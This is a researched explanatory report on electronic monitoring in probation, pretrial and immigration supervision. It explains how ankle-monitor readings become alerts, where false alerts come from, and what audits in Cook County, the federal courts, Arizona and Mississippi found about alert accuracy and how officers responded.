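# Automated alerts and detention in electronic monitoring and probation

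## How do electronic monitoring and probation work, and where do machines enter the decision?

Electronic monitoring means supervising a person in the community with a worn device or a phone that reports location, presence at home or alcohol use. Courts, parole boards and immigration agencies impose it on people they might otherwise hold in custody, and on some they would have left free. In this report, "wearer" means anyone under such supervision, including people who carry a phone instead of wearing a device.

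Electronic monitoring came on the market in 1984. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Location Monitoring* (2023), a review of American studies, agencies at first used it almost exclusively for people already convicted. Lake County, Illinois, extended it to defendants awaiting trial in 1986, and nearly three in four US jurisdictions now have it as an option at release hearings. England and Wales adopted monitoring in 1999, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload*.

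### Who orders a monitor

Pretrial release lets a person who has been charged with a crime but not convicted live at home until the case ends. In deciding whether to release someone, American judges may consider only whether the person will return to court and whether other people will be safe. A judge who has doubts about either can require electronic monitoring as a condition of release. In England and Wales, pretrial release is called court bail.

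Probation is a sentence in which a convicted person serves some or all of the penalty in the community, supervised by a probation officer and under conditions that the judge sets. The nearest English equivalents are community orders and suspended sentences. Under parole, a parole board or prison authority releases a prisoner before the sentence ends, also on conditions, which English law calls a licence.

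Immigration supervision is civil, and the people under it may never have faced a criminal charge. The government uses it to keep track of them while it decides whether to deport them. The immigration agency's own staff can impose a monitoring device without going to a judge. In the United States, that agency is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In a memo of 9 June 2025, ICE told its staff to put ankle monitors on everyone in its supervision programme "whenever possible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025).

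A person's legal status also determines who responds to a breach. *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a study by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes the arrangement for England and Wales. Police respond to breaches of court bail, and the person may be held in custody until trial. Probation staff respond to breaches by people serving community sentences, whom they can send back to court, and by people released from prison on licence, who can be returned to prison. The Home Office, the interior ministry, requests the tags in immigration cases and responds to breaches, and it can detain the person for removal from the country.

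Responsibility for supervision is more divided in the United States. In Indiana, people on monitors are supervised by probation departments, community corrections agencies, pretrial services, contractors and a sheriff's work-release programme, according to the Indiana Justice Reinvestment Advisory Council's *Electronic Monitoring Annual Report for Calendar Year 2025*. Most of the adults monitored there have been convicted. In the last quarter of 2025, agencies reported 2,457 adults on monitors only as pretrial defendants, compared with 12,543 who were serving a sentence or had several cases at once.

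### The devices

A radio-frequency home unit pairs an ankle transmitter with a receiver in the wearer's home and shows only whether the two are in range of each other. A GPS ankle monitor uses satellite signals to locate the wearer wherever they go and sends the location over the mobile phone network. An alcohol sensor, also worn on the ankle, measures alcohol in sweat. A check-in app lets a supervised person prove their identity and location on request, usually with a photograph of their face.

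GPS is the most common of these in England and Wales. According to justice ministry figures reported by the Prisoners' Advice Service, a legal charity, 57% of wearers had a location device in March 2026, 31% had a curfew device and 18% had an alcohol sensor. The shares total more than 100%, so some people must have had more than one device.

Most agencies hire vendors, private companies that supply devices, software or call-centre staff, rather than build or run the equipment themselves. In England and Wales, Allied Universal provides the tags and the monitoring system, and Serco fits the tags and watches the results.

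### How many people

*Electronic monitoring in practice*, an October 2026 report by the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates, states that 27,847 people were on electronic monitors in England and Wales in June 2026, a rise of more than 2,300 over the year. That figure is for a single point in time, and many more people are monitored over twelve months. The latest monthly figure from the Ministry of Justice is 27,496, for 30 September 2026. Of those, 10,290 were out of prison on licence, 9,060 were on court bail, 4,041 were on immigration bail, 4,003 were serving court sentences, and about a hundred were high-risk cases.

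These counts are less reliable than they look. The total was 28,687 in March, and Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026) attributes the fall by June to the removal of expired records rather than a cut in tagging. There is an error in the other direction too. In March officials were reviewing around 8,900 cases, about 24% of the people who should have had a tag, in which the records showed a live order but no device. The National Audit Office notes that some of those orders had stayed open by mistake, but nobody could say how many.

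The United States has no national count of people on electronic monitors because no law requires one. The best substitute is a Vera Institute of Justice report based on requests to agencies in all 50 states and 800 counties. *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024) estimates that 254,700 adults were on monitors in 2021, with 150,700 monitored through the criminal courts and prisons and 103,900 through ICE. The ICE figure rose to 360,000 in 2022, which brought the national total to about half a million. The latest figure for the criminal system is still from 2021.

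The number of people ICE monitors electronically has since fallen by about half, but supervision has become harsher as more of them are put on ankle monitors. *ICE Alternatives to Detention Programs*, by TRAC, a data project at Syracuse University, describes more than three million people on ICE's docket who are not detained, most of whom only have to check in about once a year. A minority, 180,701 people in the spring of 2026, are monitored more closely by ankle device, phone app or telephone. *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026) cites ICE data showing that 53,192 people wore an ankle monitor on 11 July 2026, up from 20,012 in the first count of the current administration. Two organisations have brought a class action against the policy.

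Some local figures are more recent. Citizens for Juvenile Justice's *E-Carceration* (2025) counts about 3,800 people on GPS in Massachusetts on any given day, including more than 200 children awaiting trial. Indiana, with a similar population, had 10,631 adults on monitors at the end of 2025, though that figure includes every kind of device. Cook County, which contains Chicago, had 3,048 people on its programme in May 2026, according to Baichwal's report for the local television station ABC7, *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL* (2026).

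### One case, from rule to revocation

A hypothetical woman on probation in an American county has a curfew from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and a radio-frequency receiver in her kitchen.

A judge orders the curfew, and an officer or a vendor's clerk types the hours into the monitoring software. People can make mistakes at this stage, before any device has taken a reading. In England and Wales, the National Audit Office found high error rates in the orders that agencies send to Serco.

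At 7:20 one evening, the receiver stops picking up the signal from her ankle. She may have gone out, or she may be at home with something blocking the signal. The software compares the missing signal with the curfew hours and generates an alert, a message that a reading matches a rule for a possible breach. No person has been involved so far, and the sequence may have taken seconds.

Alerts are usually reviewed by a person, either someone in a call centre or the wearer's own probation officer, who opens the alert, may phone the wearer, and then closes it or passes it on. In England and Wales, Serco's staff do the first part of this work from a centre that runs day and night, and they send officials a file called a breach pack. Under its contract, Serco has 29 to 53 hours after a breach to deliver the details, which is longer than some of the officials who receive them had expected.

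From there, people carry out the legal steps. The probation officer files a violation report and asks a judge for a warrant, which the judge signs or refuses. Some systems let an officer arrest without one. If the judge signs it, police arrest her. At a hearing, a judge decides whether she broke the curfew, under standards of proof that vary with her legal status. If the judge finds that she did, the judge may warn her, change the conditions or order revocation, the decision by a court or board to end release or probation and jail the person.

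Formally, people make every decision after the alert. But none of them saw what happened at 7:20, and unless she has a witness or a receipt, the device's record may be their only evidence. How often an alert leads to detention is also hard to learn. The National Audit Office lists the number of breaches that lead to enforcement in England and Wales as "unknown".

The process from alert to detention can be much shorter in immigration cases. The agency that ordered the monitor also receives the alert and can make the arrest itself, so fewer independent people are involved.

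### Technical violations

Being out at 7:20 is a technical violation, a breach of a supervision rule that is not itself a new offence. The category also covers late payment of monitoring fees and forgetting to charge the battery, which Zhang and colleagues list among the lapses that can put a wearer in jail.

Monitored people receive more technical violations than similar people without monitors. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reviewed two American studies that matched monitored defendants with unmonitored ones of similar background and charges. In Santa Clara County, California, courts revoked release for a technical violation in 16.8% of cases with GPS and 4.3% without. Arrest rates in the two groups were almost identical (4.8% and 4.3%), and people on GPS were more likely to appear in court (91.8% against 77.4%). In a federal district in New Jersey, 44.8% of monitored defendants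 received a technical violation, compared with 32.6% of unmonitored defendants.

One explanation for the extra violations is that judges put monitors on people who were going to break rules anyway. Matching reduces that problem but does not remove it. In the New Jersey data, however, the monitored group had fewer violations than the comparison group when the researchers left out violations of the monitoring conditions, so the excess came from those conditions. Defendants the court's own assessment rated as low-risk fared worst in this respect, because they had more technical violations with no drop in arrests to offset them.

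In a Texas study in the same review, a GPS violation was associated with a fourfold increase in the likelihood of revocation. The reviewers suggest that the system may respond more severely to GPS violations than to failed drug tests or missed payments.

### Five degrees of automation

"Automated" can mean different things along this chain, so this section separates five degrees of automation by how much happens before a person has to act.

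1. The machine records. It stores readings, and nobody looks at them until a person has a reason to, such as a detective checking where a wearer was on a certain night.
2. The machine flags. Software picks out a reading and puts it in front of someone, who decides what it means and whether to do anything.
3. The machine recommends. Along with the alert comes a proposed response, for instance a severity score or a suggestion to seek a warrant, which a person accepts or rejects.
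4. The machine triggers a default. A consequence follows unless someone intervenes, as when an uncleared alert turns into a violation after a fixed time.
5. The machine acts alone. Software imposes the consequence, and no person has a chance to stop it first. A program that issued arrest warrants for missed check-ins would belong here.

Most monitoring systems flag cases for a reviewer or set defaults, and the two differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Where software only flags, an unread alert leaves the wearer at home. That appears to be the position in much of England and Wales, where police and probation staff told the National Audit Office that poor information and a lack of capacity limit how promptly they can respond. Inaction there puts the public at risk, including any victim whom the curfew or zone was meant to protect. Under a default, the case moves forward automatically,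 so inaction works against the wearer. An agency can also slide from flagging to a default without buying new software if its staff get into the habit of forwarding every alert.

Simple rules written by people produce most alerts. They check whether the transmitter is in range during curfew hours, whether the wearer is inside a forbidden zone, or whether an alcohol reading is above a set level. Very little of this monitoring involves machine learning, in which software works out its own patterns from examples. The main exception is check-in apps such as ICE's SmartLINK, which use machine learning to match a face to a stored photograph.

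Even a simple rule can affect many people. Until January 2026, a wearer in Cook County committed a "major violation" after an unapproved absence of 48 hours. The county's chief judge, Charles Beach, cut that to three hours. Elapsed time alone now makes an absence a major violation, unless someone has approved it. Before the change, the court classed 4% of wearers as missing; by May 2026 it was 8%, or about 244 people. Baichwal reports the court's caution that the earlier definition was more lenient, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Some of the increase may come from the new threshold rather than from changes in wearers' behavior.

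## How does an ankle monitor turn a position reading into an alert?

A GPS ankle monitor calculates its position, stores it and sends it to a server, where software checks it against a map and a timetable. At nearly every step, an engineer, a vendor or a probation officer has chosen a number, such as how many minutes an absence may last before it counts. These choices greatly affect how often a wearer who has done nothing wrong must explain a reading to an officer.

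*Monitoring and Intervention* (Johnson, Tucker and Wang, 2018) models monitoring mathematically, using electronic tagging as its worked example. In the model, the rule for triggering an alert tests a judgement the system has already recorded, such as "inside" or "outside". The wearer's behaviour affects the alert only through that record, so an error in the record carries over into the alert.

### Finding the position

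Each GPS satellite broadcasts its own location and the time. The receiver on the ankle compares when the signals arrive and converts the time differences into differences in distance. According to Heaton's *GPS Monitoring Practices in Community Supervision* (2016), a report for the US Department of Justice, most handheld units can fix latitude and longitude to within about 15 metres when at least three satellites are available. A fourth satellite adds altitude. *GeoFusion* (2026), a paper on combining uncertain locations, gives a similar range for phones, with typical errors of 1 to 20 metres.

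The timing has to be very precise because a radio signal covers 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second. A delay that small can move the calculated position by the width of a street. The atmosphere and the receiver's clock both introduce delays, and some arrangements of satellites magnify their effect.

Walls and roofs weaken satellite signals, which are already faint when they reach the ground. Tall buildings also reflect the signals, and because a reflected signal travels farther, the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite. These errors can make the recorded position drift while the device stays still, so someone asleep in a city flat can appear to be moving around on the far side of the road. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used the term "GPS drift" for inaccuracies caused by signals bouncing off buildings.

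Many devices can also estimate their position using Wi-Fi or mobile phone masts. A device can look up the location of a Wi-Fi access point it detects, or estimate its position from the signals of several masts. The U.S. federal courts' guide, *How Location Monitoring Works*, lists satellites, masts and Wi-Fi as sources for the trackers its officers use. Wi-Fi helps most indoors and between tall buildings, according to *Location Tracking Systems for Community Supervision*, a technology brief from CJTEC, a programme of the US National Institute of Justice. A position from masts is usually much coarser than a satellite fix in the open. The fallback can therefore put a wearer on the wrong street, so an officer looking at the map needs to know which method produced the position.

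### Recording and sending

3M's *One Piece GPS Offender Tracking Device (Gen 4) with Beacon User Manual* (2016) describes the whole sequence for one product, though the manual is old. The device stored a position every minute while the wearer was moving. After two minutes without motion, it went to "rest" and stored one position an hour. If a position broke a zone rule, the device began storing one every 15 seconds.

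In active mode, the device called 3M's server once an hour, or immediately if it detected a violation. Even "active" tracking could therefore show a position nearly an hour old if the device had detected no violation. In passive mode, the device called every six hours, and the officer learned of violations from the map or a daily email. Heaton also describes hybrid systems, which are passive until an event such as a zone breach or a low battery switches them to active reporting.

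All of this depends on mobile coverage. Where coverage is weak, the problem is usually missing reports rather than inaccurate positions, because the device may know where it is but be unable to send that information. 3M's device kept redialling until it connected, then sent everything it had stored. CJTEC notes that location systems still perform badly in rural areas, where cellular service is poor.

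### Zones, schedules and grace periods

The software next compares each position with the wearer's zones. An inclusion zone is an area the wearer must stay inside at set times, such as home during a curfew. An exclusion zone is an area the wearer must keep out of, such as the streets around a victim's house. In 3M's software, an officer set the curfew by dragging across a grid of half-hour blocks, so selecting one extra block by mistake confined the wearer for another thirty minutes. The officer drew exclusion zones on a map, with a default size of 600 feet (about 183 metres).

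Where the officer draws a zone's boundary matters as much as the receiver's accuracy. If an inclusion zone follows the walls of a small house, an ordinary error of 15 metres is enough to make the wearer appear to be outside it. A wider zone prevents that, but it also lets the wearer visit a neighbour without triggering an alert.

A grace period is the time the system waits before it treats a mismatch as a breach. 3M built in a five-minute grace period for home curfews, and the officer could add more. If the woman in the earlier example had been wearing this equipment, her disappearance at 7:20 could not have raised a curfew alarm before 7:25. If she had only stepped out to the bins and was back by then, there would have been no alarm.

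When the grace period runs out, the software assigns the event a category, such as "home curfew" or "exclusion zone", and notifies the contact the officer chose when enrolling the wearer. That contact typically sees the category before any of the readings behind it.

### Home beacons

A home beacon detects only whether the ankle device is within range, like the radio-frequency receiver in the earlier example, so it doesn't rely on indoor coordinates. 3M's beacon had a default range of up to 150 feet, which the officer could reduce to 100 or 50. Once the ankle device had been in range for two minutes, it switched off its GPS, so there were no positions to drift. It recorded the wearer as "away" only after five consecutive minutes out of range.

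The federal courts' guide rates radio-frequency equipment as the most effective way to verify that someone is at home during set hours, although it is older and simpler than GPS. The guide also ranks it as less restrictive than GPS. Beacons are now common in GPS programmes too, in homes and workplaces, partly because they save battery power.

A beacon with a range of 150 feet can count a wearer as home when they are in the garden or, in a block of flats, in a neighbour's home. 3M warned that all its ranges were approximate and varied with the surroundings, so the far end of a large house might count as "away". The beacon also generated an alert when it lost mains power or someone moved it, so a power cut or a thorough cleaning could trigger one even if the wearer had not left the house. The manual told officers to put the beacon on a hard surface where people would not move it often.

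### Alerts about the device

Many alerts concern the equipment rather than the wearer's location. Oklahoma's *GPS Alerts and Violations* (2026), part of the state's corrections policy, defines the alerts its officers receive.

| Alert | What sets it off | What the wearer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | The charge is getting low | Vibration and a red light |
| Critical battery | Less than ten minutes of power remain | Vibration and a red light |
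| Motion without GPS | 20 minutes of movement within an hour, with no satellite signal | Vibration and a red light |
| Unable to connect | The device misses a scheduled call and then a 90-minute grace period | Nothing |
| Strap | Damage to the strap, or its removal | Nothing, unless the officer turns vibration on |
| Tamper | Damage to the device itself | Nothing, unless the officer turns vibration on |

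None of the listed alerts is triggered by the wearer staying still. On 3M's device, a lack of motion only reduced how often the device stored a position. Oklahoma's alert is triggered when the wearer is moving and the device cannot determine the wearer's location.

According to the policy, the "unable to connect" alert is "normally due to poor cellular coverage in the area", which is not misconduct. The device does not notify the wearer of this alert, so they cannot respond by walking to a spot with better reception. If a device is due to call once an hour, it can be silent for two and a half hours before the alert appears. This delay spares people who live in places with patchy coverage, but an officer may not know during that time that contact has stopped.

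A strap or tamper alert indicates the condition of the hardware but not who or what caused the damage. The wearer is not the only possible cause, since 3M designed its straps to last only nine months to a year.

Wearers have more control over battery alerts, though not complete control. 3M's device ran for 24 to 30 hours on a full charge and took more than two hours to recharge, so missing one evening's charge could cause a breach. According to the manual, battery life also depended partly on how many violations the device recorded. False zone alerts caused by drift could therefore help drain the battery and lead to a low-battery alert. Some newer devices can run for over 100 hours, but agencies generally still require daily charging. CJTEC says this is to keep people in a routine.

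The thresholds have barely changed in ten years, even though receivers have improved. Oklahoma uses the same figures as 3M's manual, 20 minutes of movement and 90 minutes of grace, and much of the same wording.

### The American standard

The main technical benchmark is the National Institute of Justice's *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard* (2016). Outdoors, with a clear view of the sky, a device must report a position within 10 metres of the true one 90% of the time. Inside a structure that imitates the shielding of a home, it must be within 30 metres 90% of the time. The system must be able to record one position a minute. If it tracks actively, it must also be able to upload at least every 15 minutes and report a zone breach within four minutes. If someone cuts the strap, the device must log the event within five seconds and report it to the data centre within three minutes.

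The accuracy requirement puts no limit on how far out the other 10% of readings may be. At one reading a minute, a device that only just passed could show a person who is at home as more than 30 metres away 144 times a day. Not all of those errors would place the person across a zone boundary, and good products presumably do better than the minimum. But the performance requirements set no maximum rate of false zone alerts. They focus mainly on catching breaches quickly, which is what agencies buying the equipment mostly asked for.

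The National Institute of Justice's *The Role of Equipment Performance Standards in Correctional Settings* (2017) explains that the institute is not a regulator and that neither manufacturers nor agencies have to adopt its standards, including the one for trackers. At that time, there was no programme to test trackers against that standard. Agencies often receive refurbished devices under their service contracts, which made such a programme harder to set up.

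A purchaser can still make the standard binding by contract, and some now do. NASPO ValuePoint's *Electronic Monitoring* (2026), the summary of a purchasing agreement led by Nevada, states that all proposed tracking systems "must adhere" to it. The agreement took effect on 1 June 2026 with eight vendors, including the American arm of Allied Universal, the company that supplies the tags in England and Wales. The standard is probably a reasonable minimum for such a contract. The US Government Accountability Office compared a draft of it with the requirements of nine agencies and found the draft at least as rigorous in 81% of comparisons and less rigorous in 6%.

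### An illustrative calculation

The following example shows why a tiny error rate can still produce many alerts. Its numbers are invented, except for the rate of one reading a minute.

A device that takes one reading a minute takes 1,440 a day. If a wearer stays at home all day without a beacon, the device never goes to rest, and 0.1% of readings mistakenly fall outside the zone, it will record about 1.4 false exits a day (1,440 × 0.001 = 1.44). The officer would receive about ten false alerts a week, even though 99.9% of the readings correctly place the wearer inside the zone.

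One remedy is to send an alert only after three bad readings in a row. If errors were independent, like coin tosses, the chance that any three consecutive readings were all wrong would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. At 1,440 readings a day, this wearer could expect about one false exit every 1,900 years.

Indoor errors often come in runs, because the walls and the building across the road stay where they are, and whatever spoiled one reading will often spoil the next. If the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but a bad reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a run begins about once every three and a half days and lasts five readings on average. Of these runs, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) last for at least three readings, so the monitor sends a false alert about every five and a half days. The three-reading rule filters out only about a third of the runs.

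Faster sampling can weaken the rule further. Equipment such as 3M's stores a position every 15 seconds once a violation begins, so three bad readings can arrive within half a minute, when reflections off the same wall will hardly have changed. It is better to wait for a set number of minutes than for a set number of readings.

The U.S. Courts report that federal officers receive two to three alerts per monitored person per month that need immediate investigation. The unfiltered example would produce about 43 a month, and the clustered one, with its three-reading rule, between five and six. The comparison is rough because the federal figure includes every type of urgent alert, true or false, and excludes alerts that can wait. But it suggests that a working programme needs either some combination of beacons, wider zones and longer grace periods, or an error rate much lower than 0.1%. Finding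 out how many false alerts remain after that would require an agency's own alert records.

A longer grace period delays alerts for real exits as well as false ones, because the software cannot distinguish them while it waits. A five-minute delay matters little for a curfew but may matter a great deal for an exclusion zone. An adult walks 600 feet in a little over two minutes, so someone could cross a zone of 3M's default size and reach the victim's door before any alert went out. A sensible agency would set a short grace period for exclusion zones, accepting more false alerts there, and a longer one for curfews. Cook County faced the same trade-off on a larger scale when it cut the time before an absence becomes a major violation.

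### What wearers know about the tolerances

Wearers often have to guess these settings, which officers can look up. For *Living Inside the Black Box*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 men and 8 women, aged 26 to 55, who had been under electronic monitoring in China's community corrections system for at least three months. They found their first participants through local judicial offices and the rest through referrals. Most participants wore GPS ankle devices. A location outside the boundary, a missed check-in or a flat battery could lead to a warning, a loss of points or a further review.

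All 24 people said they remained unsure how the system would interpret their data. They said they received no usable documentation on how long the battery lasted, how far past a boundary a reading could fall before it counted, or how late a check-in could be. They did not see the screens officials used or the criteria for ambiguous records. One man learned that readings could drift when the record placed him slightly outside his zone while he was walking near his front door. Another tested how much of his zone was safe to use by standing still at its edge and watching the dot on his phone move out and back.

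Almost everyone tried small experiments like this, which they described as a way to avoid accidental violations, but one person was too frightened to try any.

Twenty of the 24 people restricted themselves more than the rules required, coming home well before curfew and keeping away from boundaries. One construction worker took a ten-minute detour to avoid a street he was allowed to use, because it ran close to the boundary and his recorded position might drift. The other four understood the limits well enough to use most of their permitted area, and three of the 20 did the same for particular rules they understood. Some people kept thinking about the limits after the device came off. Nearly three months later, one woman still thought about where she could go and when she had to be back.

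A wearer who stays far enough from the boundary will cause few false alerts, but will in effect be confined to a smaller zone than the one the authorities imposed. The illustrative calculation leaves out this added restriction, and counting alerts cannot detect it.

The study is small and covers one country's system. It relies on what participants remembered and chose to tell, and some may have played down their risk-taking because recruitment began at the offices that supervise them. Meng and colleagues had no device logs and interviewed no officials, so they cannot show how often the equipment was wrong or whether the tolerances that participants inferred were the real ones. They also cannot confirm one participant's suspicion that the authorities may have kept the rules vague on purpose. The study is good evidence that uncertainty can change how people behave, but it reveals little about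 how common this is elsewhere.

One argument for keeping tolerances private is that if an agency announces a ten-minute grace period, some people will treat their curfew as ten minutes later. Meng and colleagues propose giving wearers practical guidance instead of detailed enforcement rules: an estimate of the position's accuracy, clear expectations about charging, an explanation of any ambiguous alert and a way to contest it. Little of that would help someone who wanted to break the rules. Oklahoma has gone further in one respect, because its 20-minute and 90-minute thresholds are on a public website.

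## How often are ankle-monitor alerts wrong?

In Cook County, Illinois, more than 80% of the alerts that the sheriff's office received from its monitoring vendor were false positives, according to an analysis by a University of Chicago research lab. *False Alarms*, by Chapman and Frazier, takes the figure from presentation slides that a non-profit group obtained through a public records request. Few agencies have released comparable figures. The Cook County figure is a false-alert share, the proportion of all alerts that are false, which differs from the chance that a wearer who obeys the rules will trigger an alert.

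### The Cook County figure

More than 80% of the alerts that the vendor, Track Group, sent to the sheriff's office and its call centre were false, and staff had to review each of them by hand. Prison Policy Initiative's *Not an alternative* dates this finding to 2021. The programme had about 3,000 wearers and generated many thousands of alerts a day. The lab, Radical Innovation for Social Change, warned that reviewing false alerts could distract staff from serious ones. It supplied the sheriff's office with software and analysis for the programme, so it was working for the county, not campaigning against it.

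Chapman and Frazier do not give the period the slides covered or, more importantly, explain how the lab decided that an alert was false. If the lab relied on how call-centre staff had closed each alert, the 80% would include some real breaches that wearers had persuaded staff were false alerts, and the other 20% would include some false alerts that staff took to be real. The figure is good evidence that most alerts in this programme were false, but it is too imprecise to settle whether the true share was 78% or 88%.

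Wearers' accounts are consistent with it. Shannon Ross, who spent about 18 months on a monitor and was then acquitted of a gun charge, said his device sent false alarms daily and that officers came to his home more than 20 times. The public defender's office knew of at least three monitors that had gone off while the wearer stood in front of a judge. But Chapman and Frazier sought out people who had had trouble with their monitors, so these accounts can't show what a typical wearer experienced.

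One case helps to explain where the alerts come from. Officers handcuffed Charles Bobock five times in eight days in May 2022 over alleged absences. The sheriff's office blamed "environmental interference" at his home, apparently a garage. He then moved in with a neighbour, and in more than a week there he had one message about signal strength and one visit. A week is short, and other things may have changed too. But if the building was the cause, one address can produce dozens of false alerts while the same equipment works well at a neighbour's home.

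A home beacon is the usual fix for an address where monitoring works poorly. The sheriff's office had supplied beacons to 178 of the roughly 3,000 people in the programme. Bobock said officers told him he had not reached the threshold for one, and a spokesperson would not say what the threshold was. The office said instead that the site made a beacon impossible. About 13% of the people who had a beacon needed more than one.

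Cook County's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022) attributes the programme's heavier workload to rapid growth since 2020 in the number of people wearing monitors and to the county's move to GPS.

### What counts as false

Published counts of false alerts are hard to compare because people define "false" differently. In this report, an alert is false if the event it describes did not happen. An alert that a man left home at 3 a.m. is false if he was in bed. An alert that the device lost its satellite signal is usually true, although the wearer may have done nothing wrong. Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, counts every signal loss in Wisconsin in one month of 2017 as a false alarm, which gives more than two per person per day. By the narrower definition used here, many of those alerts were accurate reports of poor reception.

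Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms* describes a different problem in Los Angeles County, which had some 4,900 prohibited areas, about one for every square mile. John Tuchek, a probation officer, said that riding one metro line past the schools along it would set off ten alerts. The positions in those alerts may well have been correct, but Tuchek still called such alerts false positives because they did not indicate danger. Preventing them required redrawing the zones or setting the software to ignore people crossing them by train, since a better receiver would not have helped.

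So a high count of "false" alerts may come from a bad signal, a bad rule or both, and an agency that wants fewer of them has to know the cause.

### The federal system

*Pretrial Supervision* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined location monitoring in the federal courts. GAO counted 1.1 million alerts from 2018 to 2022, 44% of them between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. If all the alerts came from the 43,989 people GAO counted on pretrial monitoring in those years, that is an average of about 25 per person.

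Nobody knows how many of the 1.1 million alerts were false. After investigating an urgent alert, which the courts call a "key alert", a federal officer types a summary into a free-text box in the case management system. One officer may write "poor cell coverage", another "device error", and a third may record only that the matter is closed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which manages the programme, would have had to read the entries one by one to learn the causes, and it was not doing so.

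GAO therefore surveyed the chiefs of all 93 federal pretrial services offices in early 2023, and 79 replied. Of those, 68 (86%) said connection problems from poor cellular service had been moderately or extremely challenging in the past year. Sixty-three said the same about malfunctions due to defects, and 54 about poor GPS signal. These answers show how much trouble the chiefs thought each problem caused, but not how many alerts it produced. A chief could give the same answer about a fault that occurs weekly and one that occurs nightly.

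A footnote in the report has the only hard numbers on faulty equipment. According to the contractor, the failure rate was 3.6% for returned GPS equipment and 8.2% for returned radio-frequency equipment. Because these rates cover only returned devices, they don't measure how often alerts are wrong. Officials and the contractor both told GAO that devices returned as faulty usually work properly, and that poor surroundings or bad installation had caused the trouble.

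That explanation is plausible, although the contractor has an interest in it and a bench test might miss an intermittent fault. If most of the devices that officers complain about work properly, replacing them will not stop the alerts, because even a working device will lose its signal in a concrete basement.

Installation errors are easier to fix. The Administrative Office reviews each district every five years, and GAO examined the results of 114 reviews from 2017 to 2021. In 60 of them, officers had not done a proper range test during installation. This test checks that the device allows the wearer the right amount of movement at home, and a wrong setting can cause both false alerts and missed absences. In 33 reviews, officers had not followed policy when installing the equipment. Installation errors probably caused some federal false alerts, but the courts cannot tell how many because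 the causes were not recorded.

GAO made four recommendations, which covered recording the cause of each key alert in a sortable field, analysing those causes, and measuring the time officers spend on alerts. GAO listed all four as still open in December 2025. The Administrative Office had just begun moving a few pilot districts to a new case system, which it expects all districts to be using in 2027. Officers in the pilot districts must now choose a finding from a list after every tamper alert, and this requirement is due to extend to other kinds of alert. The list separates verified tampering from accidental damage, medical needs, environmental causes and alerts that the officer caused.

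Tamper alerts are a sensible place to start measuring errors because the physical evidence remains. The Oklahoma Department of Corrections tells its officers to check the strap for cuts after such an alert and replace it. The courts will probably soon have a fairly trustworthy figure for the share of strap alerts that are false. Adding a drop-down menu for recording the cause of location alerts will not produce a similarly trustworthy figure, because officers can't go back and check where the person was, and those who pick "environmental" will often be guessing.

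### Arizona's early experience

The complaint is almost as old as large-scale GPS monitoring. Arizona made GPS monitoring mandatory for adults on probation for dangerous crimes against children. In *Examining GPS Monitoring Alerts Triggered By Sex Offenders*, Armstrong and Freeman (2011) studied the resulting alerts in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. They interviewed staff and used the probation department's alert records from about the first two years. Their data covered everyone in the county who received such a sentence after 1 November 2006, so the results do not depend on which wearers chose to complain. There were 154 such people, according to *Gaylene Armstrong*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the lead researcher's work.

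Armstrong and Freeman found that equipment alerts from lost satellite signals took up a disproportionate amount of officers' time. Wearers seldom broke the rules about where they could be and when, and true violations were more likely to involve tampering. The researchers worried that officers who kept answering alerts without a violation would become complacent about the alerts that mattered. Their count covers all such alerts, a broader category than what this report calls false alerts.

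A 2007 study for the Arizona legislature found more than 35,000 false alerts from 140 wearers, or about 250 per person, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. Calculating the share of alerts that were false would also require the number of genuine alerts.

Receivers have improved since then, so the Arizona numbers don't describe current equipment. But the Chicago analysis, which is about 14 years newer than the legislative study, still found that most alerts were false. One reason may be that agencies used the better equipment to watch more people more closely.

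### Mississippi's log

Mississippi's legislative audit committee, PEER, reviewed electronic monitoring after a shop cashier died in September 2022 in an incident involving a man on house arrest who was wearing a device. Its unusually detailed count, in *A Review of Electronic Monitoring Oversight by the Mississippi Department of Corrections* (2023), found 41,467 key alerts from October through December 2022, or about 450 a day. The count covered 11 types of alert in three groups: no GPS signal, unapproved entry or departure, and device tampering. Officers were receiving notices in 57 categories, so their full load was probably heavier.

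Between 2017 and 2022, the state had an average of 1,618 people on monitors, who each generated an average of between eight and nine key alerts a month. The number of wearers later grew to 2,064 on GPS in August 2024, according to *RFP Questions and Clarifications Memorandum* (Orgeron, 2024), a document for companies bidding on the state's next contract. Dividing the same number of alerts among that many wearers would still give nearly seven each a month.

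The committee found a documented response to only 15% of the 41,467 alerts. Officers had responded to 56% of the alerts about lost GPS signals, 53% of those about tampering and 0% of those about unapproved entries and departures. These percentages imply that about 30,000 alerts were in the last group. Because nobody recorded checking them, the records don't show how many were false alarms and how many were real breaches.

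The committee acknowledged that officers may have answered more alerts than they wrote down. When it checked a sample of alerts against the department's own case files, it found responses to 25% of them. But an alert can't be classed as true or false unless someone investigates it and records the outcome.

The committee recommended that the department review its 57 categories, which might reduce the number of alerts. In its 2024 bidding documents, Mississippi told vendors to allow a 30-minute grace period for curfew and equipment alerts. Waiting that long would be reckless when monitoring the area around a victim's house, but the state said it did no such monitoring.

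### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly false alerts

Tracey Harkins, a defence lawyer with many clients on monitors in Cook County, told Chapman and Frazier about a case in which the sheriff's office had admitted a technical failure. Harkins said the judge replied, "GPS is the most reliable thing in the world." Even if GPS is generally reliable, the judge could have been wrong to trust that alert.

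The numbers in this example are invented, except that the size of the programme matches Cook County's. Of 3,000 wearers, 30 breach a rule on a given day, and the monitors catch all 30. The other 2,970 do nothing wrong, but 5% of them trigger one false alert each.

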